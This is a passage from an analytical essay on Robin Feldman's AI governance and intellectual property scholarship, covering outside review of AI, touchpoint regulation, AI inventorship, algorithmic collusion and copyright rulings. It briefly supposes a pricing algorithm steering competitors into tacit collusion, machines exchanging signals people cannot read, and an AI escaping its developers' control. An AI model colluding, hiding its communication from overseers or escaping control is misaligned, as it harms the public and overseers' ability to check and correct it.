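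- Conflicts between saving money and looking after patients, as when a hospital could cut costs by letting an AI system read scans that a specialist now reads.

These standards address the 2018 scenario more directly than the FDA comparison does, because the problem in that scenario was the data. They would not catch a model that produces bad conclusions from good data.

A philosophical objection is that the comparison confuses reliance with trust. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because the system cannot be trustworthy. On this view, patients who have to depend on AI lose something they had with a doctor. Feldman can accept most of this, because in her account people trust the institution that reviewed the system, and an institution consists of people who can honor or betray the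 public's trust. But patients' confidence in a drug presumably comes partly from the doctor who prescribes it, and an outside reviewer who has never met the patient cannot replace that.

Another approach would be to skip the review and make hospitals or developers pay for mistakes. *Liability's Blind Spot*, a law review article, objects that liability can at best make medical AI trustworthy, and patients may still not trust it. This supports Feldman's interest in institutions that the public can see and recognize. But a review could also make a system safer without convincing anyone that it was safe.

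### Three kinds of harm and three kinds of actor

Outside review does not settle who is responsible when an AI system causes harm. Feldman had outlined an answer at the FTC hearing in 2018. She distinguished between "evil" that someone programmed into a system, evil that a reasonable programmer or user could have predicted, and evil that nobody could have predicted. She suggested that authorities might treat predictable evil much like deliberate evil. For unpredictable evil, they might reduce or waive a company's liability, but the company would still have to fix the problem.

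She and Stein built on this in *AI Governance in the Financial Industry* (2022). American law generally places duties on individuals or on entities such as companies, and AI is neither. Feldman and Stein describe it as a capacity that people and companies use, a "superpower" like a superhero's ability to fly. AI has no intentions, but many securities laws require scienter, a guilty state of mind. Financial regulators also tend to look at a firm's size or sophistication, which Feldman and Stein argue does little to predict what an AI system might do.

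They call their alternative "touchpoint regulation". A touchpoint is a place where AI most tangibly meets the wider financial system. At each one, a regulator would ask which kind of harm had occurred and what part the creators, intermediaries and users of the AI had each played. A harm that a system's creator could reasonably have predicted may have been unforeseeable to its user, or the other way around.

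For example, a software company (the creator) might build a model that predicts whether mortgage borrowers will repay. A credit-data firm (the intermediary) adapts the model and sells access to it, and a bank (the user) uses it to decide on applications. The bank's decision on each application is one touchpoint. There is another if the bank sells the loans to investors, who then depend on the same predictions.

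If the bank has the model reject applicants from certain neighborhoods in order to exclude a racial minority, it planned the harm and the case is easy. The case is harder if nobody gave the model information about race, but it learned to use postal codes, which in many American cities are closely related to race. A competent creator would have tested for this. A small bank with no access to the training data might not have known how the model worked, but it could have noticed the pattern in its decisions, because mortgage lenders generally have to record applicants' race. The creator and the bank could each be responsible for what they should have seen.

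Suppose a payroll company changes the format of its records, and the model starts to treat steady wages as a sign of trouble and rejects thousands of reliable borrowers. The creator will say nobody could have predicted it, while the borrowers will say data formats change all the time. Feldman told the FTC that it would be extraordinarily difficult to decide what a reasonable programmer could have foreseen, or even to establish what the AI had done and why. What counts as foreseeable also changes, because once one lender has had this problem, every other lender can predict it.

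The scheme is useful because it does not require finding a guilty mind in a machine. It is less new than the superpower image suggests, since in negligence cases courts already ask what a reasonable person would have foreseen. The financial incidents that Feldman and Stein cite are also mixed evidence of a gap specific to AI. Knight Capital, a trading firm, lost about $440 million in 2012 because of a botched installation of conventional software. The "Hash Crash" of 2013 fits better with Feldman's earlier work on weaponized data. Hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to report explosions at the White House, and the stock market briefly plunged, in part because trading programs acted on the false report.

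Regulators have not adopted touchpoint regulation. In February 2026 the US Treasury released a framework for managing AI risk in finance and a glossary of AI terms. Both are non-binding, but ZwillGen expects them to become a reference point for examinations and audits (*U.S. Treasury Department Publishes AI Guidance for Financial Services*, 2026).

### AI systems and drugs compared

The FDA comparison is the best-known argument for outside review, and others have made it too. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) examined the agency as a model when industry leaders and regulators were calling for checks on AI before release. The report includes a section on the challenges of FDA-style intervention.

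The most obvious challenge is that a drug's composition stays the same, while an AI system may change with every update. A drug company also seeks approval for particular uses, and a trial can compare patients who took the drug with patients who did not. Nobody could list all the uses of a general-purpose model in an application.

The FDA already faces this problem, because it regulates medical devices that contain AI. According to PLOS's *Scientists argue for more FDA oversight of healthcare AI tools* (2025), Leo Celi of MIT and colleagues warned in a report to the agency that many such tools keep learning after approval, so their behavior can change unpredictably. They recommended more agile and transparent oversight, in effect defending FDA review as long as it adapts. Congress took a step in this direction in 2022 by letting device makers get a plan for later changes approved in advance.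 This works for changes the maker can describe beforehand.

McCarty (2025), in *Witnesses at hearing cite trust deficit for AI in health care*, reported that a congressional hearing in September 2025 raised questions about the FDA's legal authority over medical AI. As Feldman would have expected, witnesses also called the lack of trust a substantial obstacle to adoption.

The black box troubles the FDA's own staff as well. Some officials have said that they could accept AI models that are not fully explainable in companies' applications. But the agency's chief medical officer, Hilary Marston, warned that such models could be a problem because reviewers like to redo a company's analyses, according to Citeline's *US FDA Opinions Vary On AI's Black Box Issues. Will Uncertainty Follow?*

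Feldman's comparison holds up better here than it might seem to. The FDA can approve a drug without fully understanding how it works, because trials show what it does to patients. A reviewer could likewise judge an AI system by its results. But the results are sometimes unavailable. Dwork and Minow point out that when an algorithm predicts a person's future, nobody can check the prediction at the time. It may never be possible to check the mortgage model's rejections, because the bank does not find out whether those applicants would have repaid. A reviewer would need something like a trial, in which the bank lent to some applicants the model had rejected.

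Review can also protect established companies. Nicolas Petit, a law professor on Feldman's panel at the FTC hearing, warned that AI regulation might come to resemble drug regulation, with compliance costs that only large firms can afford. Feldman's research on citizen petitions gives this warning some support, because it concerns companies that use FDA procedures to hold off competitors. A body that reviewed AI would need rules to prevent similar abuse.

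In *AI and Trust* (2023), the security researcher Bruce Schneier agrees with Feldman that government has to create the conditions for trust, but he wants it to regulate the organizations that control and use AI rather than the AI itself. Feldman and Stein had argued that AI activity in finance is too diffuse to govern by regulating only the companies and individuals that securities law already covers.

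Recent legislation is closer to Schneier's approach. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, the most advanced general-purpose systems, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits begin in 2028. They are outside review in roughly Feldman's sense, and because they recur, they suit a changing technology better than a single approval would. But the requirement applies only to the developers of the largest models, so in the mortgage example it would not cover the bank or the data firm that adapted the model.

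## AI, intellectual property and Feldman's view of AI risk

An outside reviewer has to see how an AI system works, but companies have commercial reasons to keep that secret. In *Competition at the Dawn of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a chapter she wrote with Nick Thieme, Feldman suggested that a company with an AI-generated invention could open it to a regulator in exchange for legal protection that would expire sooner than a patent.

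### Shorter protection for AI-generated inventions

Feldman and Thieme partly modeled the trade on the FDA's data rights for drugs, according to UC Law SF. For a fixed time, usually five years for a new active ingredient, the FDA does not let generic makers rely on the trial results the original company submitted. This is a form of regulatory exclusivity, so the company does not have to sue anyone to enforce it.

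Suppose an AI system works out a new method for deciding when a car should brake. Under the proposal, its owner would show a safety regulator how the method works. If the regulator approved the method, for the next few years it would refuse to approve a rival's copy. After that, rivals could apply to use the method too.

Feldman saw three problems with giving such an invention an ordinary patent. The patent's twenty-year term is "an eternity for AI", so the invention may be worthless to everyone else when it expires. A software patent may also disclose too little about a method that brakes a car or turns down a loan. And because AI systems draw partly on the decisions of many people, it is doubtful that the program, its operator or its owner deserves all the credit.

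The trade would deal well with the 20-year term. It would also help with disclosure, although only the regulator would necessarily see inside the system, whereas anyone can read a patent. It would do least about collective contribution, because a shorter monopoly reduces what the owner earns from other people's work without giving those people anything.

A bigger difficulty is that the plan depends on companies needing a regulator's approval. American carmakers certify their own compliance with federal safety standards, and no agency approves a bank's lending model before the bank uses it. Congress would first have to create an approval process for both of Feldman's examples.

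The case for a shorter term of protection is weaker for drugs. AI may find a molecule quickly, but the company still has to spend years testing it in patients. *AI-Generated Inventions* (2024), a law review article, concludes that it is unclear whether patents are needed to encourage people to create such inventions, but that the case for patents as an incentive to bring them to market is stronger. Drugs already have FDA exclusivities, which can also be generous. UC Law SF's *Intellectual Property Scholarship and Impact* lists an article by Feldman whose title calls one of them "a substantial source of monopoly time for brand drugs".

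Others have since questioned the 20-year patent term. In October 2025 Thomas Krause, presumably the patent office's former solicitor, called two decades of exclusivity "indefensible" in the AI era, according to the legal news service MLex.

### AI systems as inventors

Feldman also opposes naming an AI system as the inventor on a patent. Patents influence people's behavior through the credit they give inventors and the threat of lawsuits for infringement, but neither affects a program. She therefore considers it neither socially desirable nor entirely coherent to list AI as an inventor.

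She repeated the argument on April 25, 2023, at a public session the patent office held to collect views on the question (USPTO, *AI Inventorship Listening Session*, 2023). The day before, the Supreme Court had declined to hear the case of Stephen Thaler, who wanted the law to accept an AI system as an inventor. According to IPWatchdog's *Speakers Conflict on Urgency of USPTO Changes to Accommodate AI* (2023), Feldman warned that "only fools rush in", said AI was still a tool, and again suggested drug data rights as a possible model.

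Corey Salsberg of the drug company Novartis thought the more pressing question was how using AI affects a person's claim to be the inventor. American law requires conception, which means the inventor must have formed a definite and complete idea of the invention in their own mind. Novartis had trained a program called JAEGER on 21,000 molecules the company had tested against malaria. The program proposed 282 new molecules that the researchers had not thought of themselves, and they chose the two most promising, tested them and found that they worked.

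Dennis Crouch, a law professor who writes the patent blog Patently-O, wanted the office to issue guidance quickly. He also proposed a special patent, possibly with a shorter term, for inventions with no direct human contribution. He and Feldman therefore disagreed more about timing than about the remedy.

The patent office's revised guidance of 2025 is close to Feldman's position because it treats AI as a tool that cannot contribute to conception, but it leaves Salsberg's problem unsolved. *AI Is Inventing Molecules*, by the patent law firm Sterne Kessler, describes researchers who asked an AI system to search roughly 24,000 approved drug products for a treatment for a rare disease. The system picked adalimumab, and a patient for whom other treatments had failed went into long-term remission. If the researchers contributed only the question, it is hard to say who conceived the treatment.

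The firm wants Congress to let an invention's owner apply for a patent without naming any inventor. That would address Feldman's objection to listing AI as an inventor, but it would remove the personal credit that she thinks motivates people.

### The AI Law & Innovation Institute

UC Law SF launched the AI Law & Innovation Institute in January 2024 as part of Feldman's Center for Innovation. According to the school's announcement, the institute aims to help courts, lawmakers and administrative agencies adapt to a technology that changes faster than the law does. It focuses on how legal institutions work, including litigation and expert agencies, and on where they need new structures or expertise. Its first three scholars came from an AI infrastructure company, a digital health company and Israel's anti-money-laundering authority.

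Feldman has advised congressional committees on regulating AI. UC Law SF's *Recent AI, Technology, and Innovation Scholarship and Engagement* also lists her presentations to working groups on AI at the Justice Department and in California, and to four divisions of the California Attorney General's office. She also testified on AI and competition before the California Law Revision Commission, which recommends changes to state law.

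The testimony is consistent with *AI and Antitrust* (Feldman and Yuen, 2024), an article published the same year as the launch. The article examines "hub-and-spoke" arrangements, in which competitors coordinate through a shared intermediary instead of talking to one another. Its example is the drug supply chain, where a few intermediaries deal with many companies.

Suppose two makers of competing drugs negotiate with the same pharmacy benefit manager. Neither knows the other's terms, but the benefit manager's algorithm has access to both and can predict how each company would react to a price cut. It could steer them toward terms under which neither gains by cutting prices. A benefit manager that keeps a share of rebates may welcome that result. American antitrust law generally requires an agreement between competitors, and the two drugmakers have not made one.

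Feldman and Yuen expect better algorithms to make this tacit collusion easier, especially where there are few intermediaries. They propose compliance rules inspired by anti-money-laundering rules, which require banks to monitor transactions and report suspicious ones. A similar duty could make companies look for collusion in their own systems before anyone had proved an agreement. But it could be expensive, and a regulator would have to define a suspicious price, which is difficult because competitors often charge similar prices for innocent reasons.

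Courts have since heard cases about pricing algorithms. Sethi (2026), in *The Algorithmic Antitrust Paradox*, cites cases over rental software, hotel rooms and health insurance. In the hotel case, *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court ruled for the hotels and their software supplier in August 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to review the decision. The hotels did not have to follow the software's recommended prices, but they usually did. Hovenkamp, in *Algorithmic Price Fixing*, thinks the appeals court was wrong.

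California has amended its antitrust law to forbid distributing a shared pricing algorithm while coercing others to adopt its prices. A coercion test may still not cover companies that willingly follow the algorithm's recommendations, the companies Feldman and Yuen worry about most.

### Less to protect, and less value in protection

Feldman's main argument about AI is that it will make many human contributions too ordinary for intellectual property law to protect. She made this argument in *Artificial Intelligence and Cracks in the Foundation of Intellectual Property* (2024) and expanded it into a book, *AI versus IP* (2025). Much of the debate is about whether AI developers infringe existing rights, or whether anyone can own what AI produces. Feldman argues that the problem she describes would remain even if the law settled both questions.

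The argument is strongest for patents. An invention does not qualify for a patent if it would have been obvious to a person with ordinary skill in the field. When ordinary researchers have AI systems that can find a solution in an afternoon, the solution starts to look obvious. Ryan Abbott had taken this idea to its limit in *The Reasonable Robot* (2020), where he wrote that "to a superintelligent AI, everything will be obvious."

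Trade secrets have a similar weakness. *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* explains that the law does not protect information that others can find out by proper means. A rival can legally buy a paint and use an AI system to deduce the recipe. If deducing it becomes easy enough, the recipe may stop being a trade secret, even if the company guards it carefully.

Copyright fits the argument less well because it has no test of obviousness. A dull poem qualifies if a person wrote it independently and with a little creativity, even if a machine could have written the same poem. That would change only if courts or Congress raised the standard. AI can still reduce the share of new works that copyright protects, because American law requires a human author.

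Feldman's concern with trademarks is their value, which depends on buyers treating them as a sign of quality. In an essay about the book for the website Rorotoko, also called *AI Versus IP* (2025), she points out that people increasingly rely on influencers and private ratings instead, and that readers pay less attention to publishing houses. This seems right, but influencers and ratings were drawing attention away from brands before generative AI, so AI is at most one cause among several.

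Elsewhere in the essay, she compares intellectual property to money, which has value only because people believe it does. She argues that if AI makes creative work seem commonplace, people may lose faith in the system that protects it. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a patent or copyright is also worth what a court will make an infringer pay, and that doesn't depend on whether the work impresses the public.

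Feldman draws her two remedies from what she calls the Allegory of the Diamond. Diamonds are expensive partly because sellers have limited the supply and partly because buyers trust the certificates that grade them. She proposes that the law protect only "the remarkable" and that a joint public and private body certify information products.

Narrower protection would fit naturally into patent law, where judges already consider how large an advance an inventor made. Copyright would need a new test of merit, but American judges have long avoided judging the quality of art. Many working illustrators and writers produce competent but unremarkable work, and they would lose the most. Feldman sensibly warns against measuring people's worth by their contributions to intellectual property, but this would not make up for their lost income.

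The certification body would issue a small label, similar to the Nutrition Facts label on American food, describing a product's sources and methods, including how far AI had generated or altered it. Feldman insists that the body should not decide what is true. The label would apply her idea of outside review to published material.

No test reliably measures how much of an essay came from a machine, whereas a laboratory can measure the sugar in a cereal. The certifier would have to rely on records kept while the work was being made and on penalties for lying. People who intend to deceive would not apply, so readers could infer little from a missing label until most honest publishers used one. The plan looks most workable for news organizations and other large publishers, which have records to inspect and a reputation to lose.

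### The copyright rulings

The book also discusses the lawsuits over training AI on copyrighted work. These depend on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Feldman said she had tried to predict where courts and the industry would go, and that she hoped her analysis would help inspire settlements. The largest settlement so far has only partly fulfilled that hope.

In June 2025, shortly before the book came out, two California judges found on the facts before them that training language models was fair use, according to Mass Law Blog's *Kadrey v. Meta*. But in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup also held the company liable for building a library of millions of illegally downloaded works. Anthropic settled the authors' piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and the settlement got final approval in July 2026, according to The Rio Times in *Where US Courts Stand on AI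 Training* (2026).

In the other case, Judge Vince Chhabria said that Meta had won because the authors suing it made the wrong arguments. He argued that AI could dilute the market by flooding it with competing works. Transformer's *The AI copyright question has no easy answers* quotes his view that "market dilution will often cause plaintiffs to decisively win" on copying's effect on the market, and therefore on fair use overall. This is close to Feldman's worry about AI making creative work commonplace, but Chhabria treats it as a reason to enforce authors' rights, while Feldman would respond by protecting fewer works.

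On September 29, 2026, a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence had no fair use defense for training a legal search tool on case summaries from Westlaw, a rival service. The court distinguished the tool from generative AI, leaving open whether training generative AI is fair use. The works in dispute were short summaries of judges' opinions, so the ruling does not suggest that courts will soon limit protection to remarkable works. The combined suits against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November, according to the Authors Alliance's *The Big Amici Party in the OpenAI Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2026).

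### Dangerous people and dangerous machines

Feldman gives her general view of AI in *Robin's Rules of Order for AI*, an undated set of four rules that was online by June 2026. In it, she calls herself both a techno-optimist and a techno-realist. In one rule, she calls for verification so that people can find out where online material came from, and she supports the same kind of label that the book does.

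Another of Feldman's rules is that "human communication should be for humans". When chatbots talk like people, users can trust them too much and spend time with them that they might have spent with other people. Feldman also thinks ordinary language is often inefficient, and would like machines to use other signals, especially with one another. The concern about trust is reasonable, but the remedy conflicts with her rule on verification. People often check AI systems by reading what the systems write, which would be harder if the systems exchanged signals nobody could read.

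She also recommends "mental gyms" to keep people's minds fit. Her main evidence is a 2025 MIT study in which people wrote essays over four months with a language model, with a search engine or with neither. Those who used the model showed weaker brain connectivity, even when they later wrote unaided. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part in the session where they switched methods, so the study is weak evidence of lasting harm. Feldman uses AI to learn. She told the Daily Journal, in *How legal professionals are using AI with Professor Robin Feldman* (2025), that she had spent a month using it to study the mathematics and science behind language models.

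In the same interview, she said that AI in its current form can never do high-level legal analysis because it gives the statistically most likely answer rather than looking for new arguments. That is hard to reconcile with the JAEGER molecules, which were new, or with her own book, which expects AI to match much of what human inventors do. Her doubts about what AI can do may also make her less worried about its risks.

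Feldman's first rule is to distinguish present dangers from distant ones. She worries less about rogue robots than about "rogue humans (or rogue nations)" using today's tools. In her main example, a hostile state feeds young Americans slightly different material on social media, watches how they react, and uses the results to stir up disorder. It might also plant false information in the data that AI systems learn from. She sees a new Cold War in which the country with the best AI will dominate, and she opposes any halt or ban. She told the Daily Journal that lawmakers should ask whether each AI bill would help America's adversaries, and reconsider any that would.

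Feldman compares the distant dangers of AI to the Y2K problem. Many older programs stored years as two digits, and experts feared that computers would fail when 1999 became 2000. Very little went wrong. Feldman concludes that imagining a disaster does not mean it will happen, and that people can work out how to avoid it.

But she also says that the quiet New Year followed "an extraordinary scramble of reprogramming". The US Commerce Department put the American cost at about $100 billion. Some of that was probably unnecessary, because several countries that did much less also had few failures. Even so, Y2K supports expensive preparation more than it supports worrying less. It was also an easier problem, with a known fault, a known repair and a fixed deadline. Nobody knows how to fix an AI system that escapes its developers' control, and developers keep building more capable systems while they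 look for a way.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, takes that danger more seriously. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing at the leading AI companies and let the government block risky training. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

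Amodei, like Feldman, opposes a general pause, and his outside testing resembles the review she has recommended since 2018. They would probably disagree about the wait, which is suspect under Feldman's test because a Chinese developer could use those months to catch up. But her test covers only what a rival gains from a delay and omits what Americans would lose if one of their own companies built a system it could not control, a risk the wait is meant to reduce.
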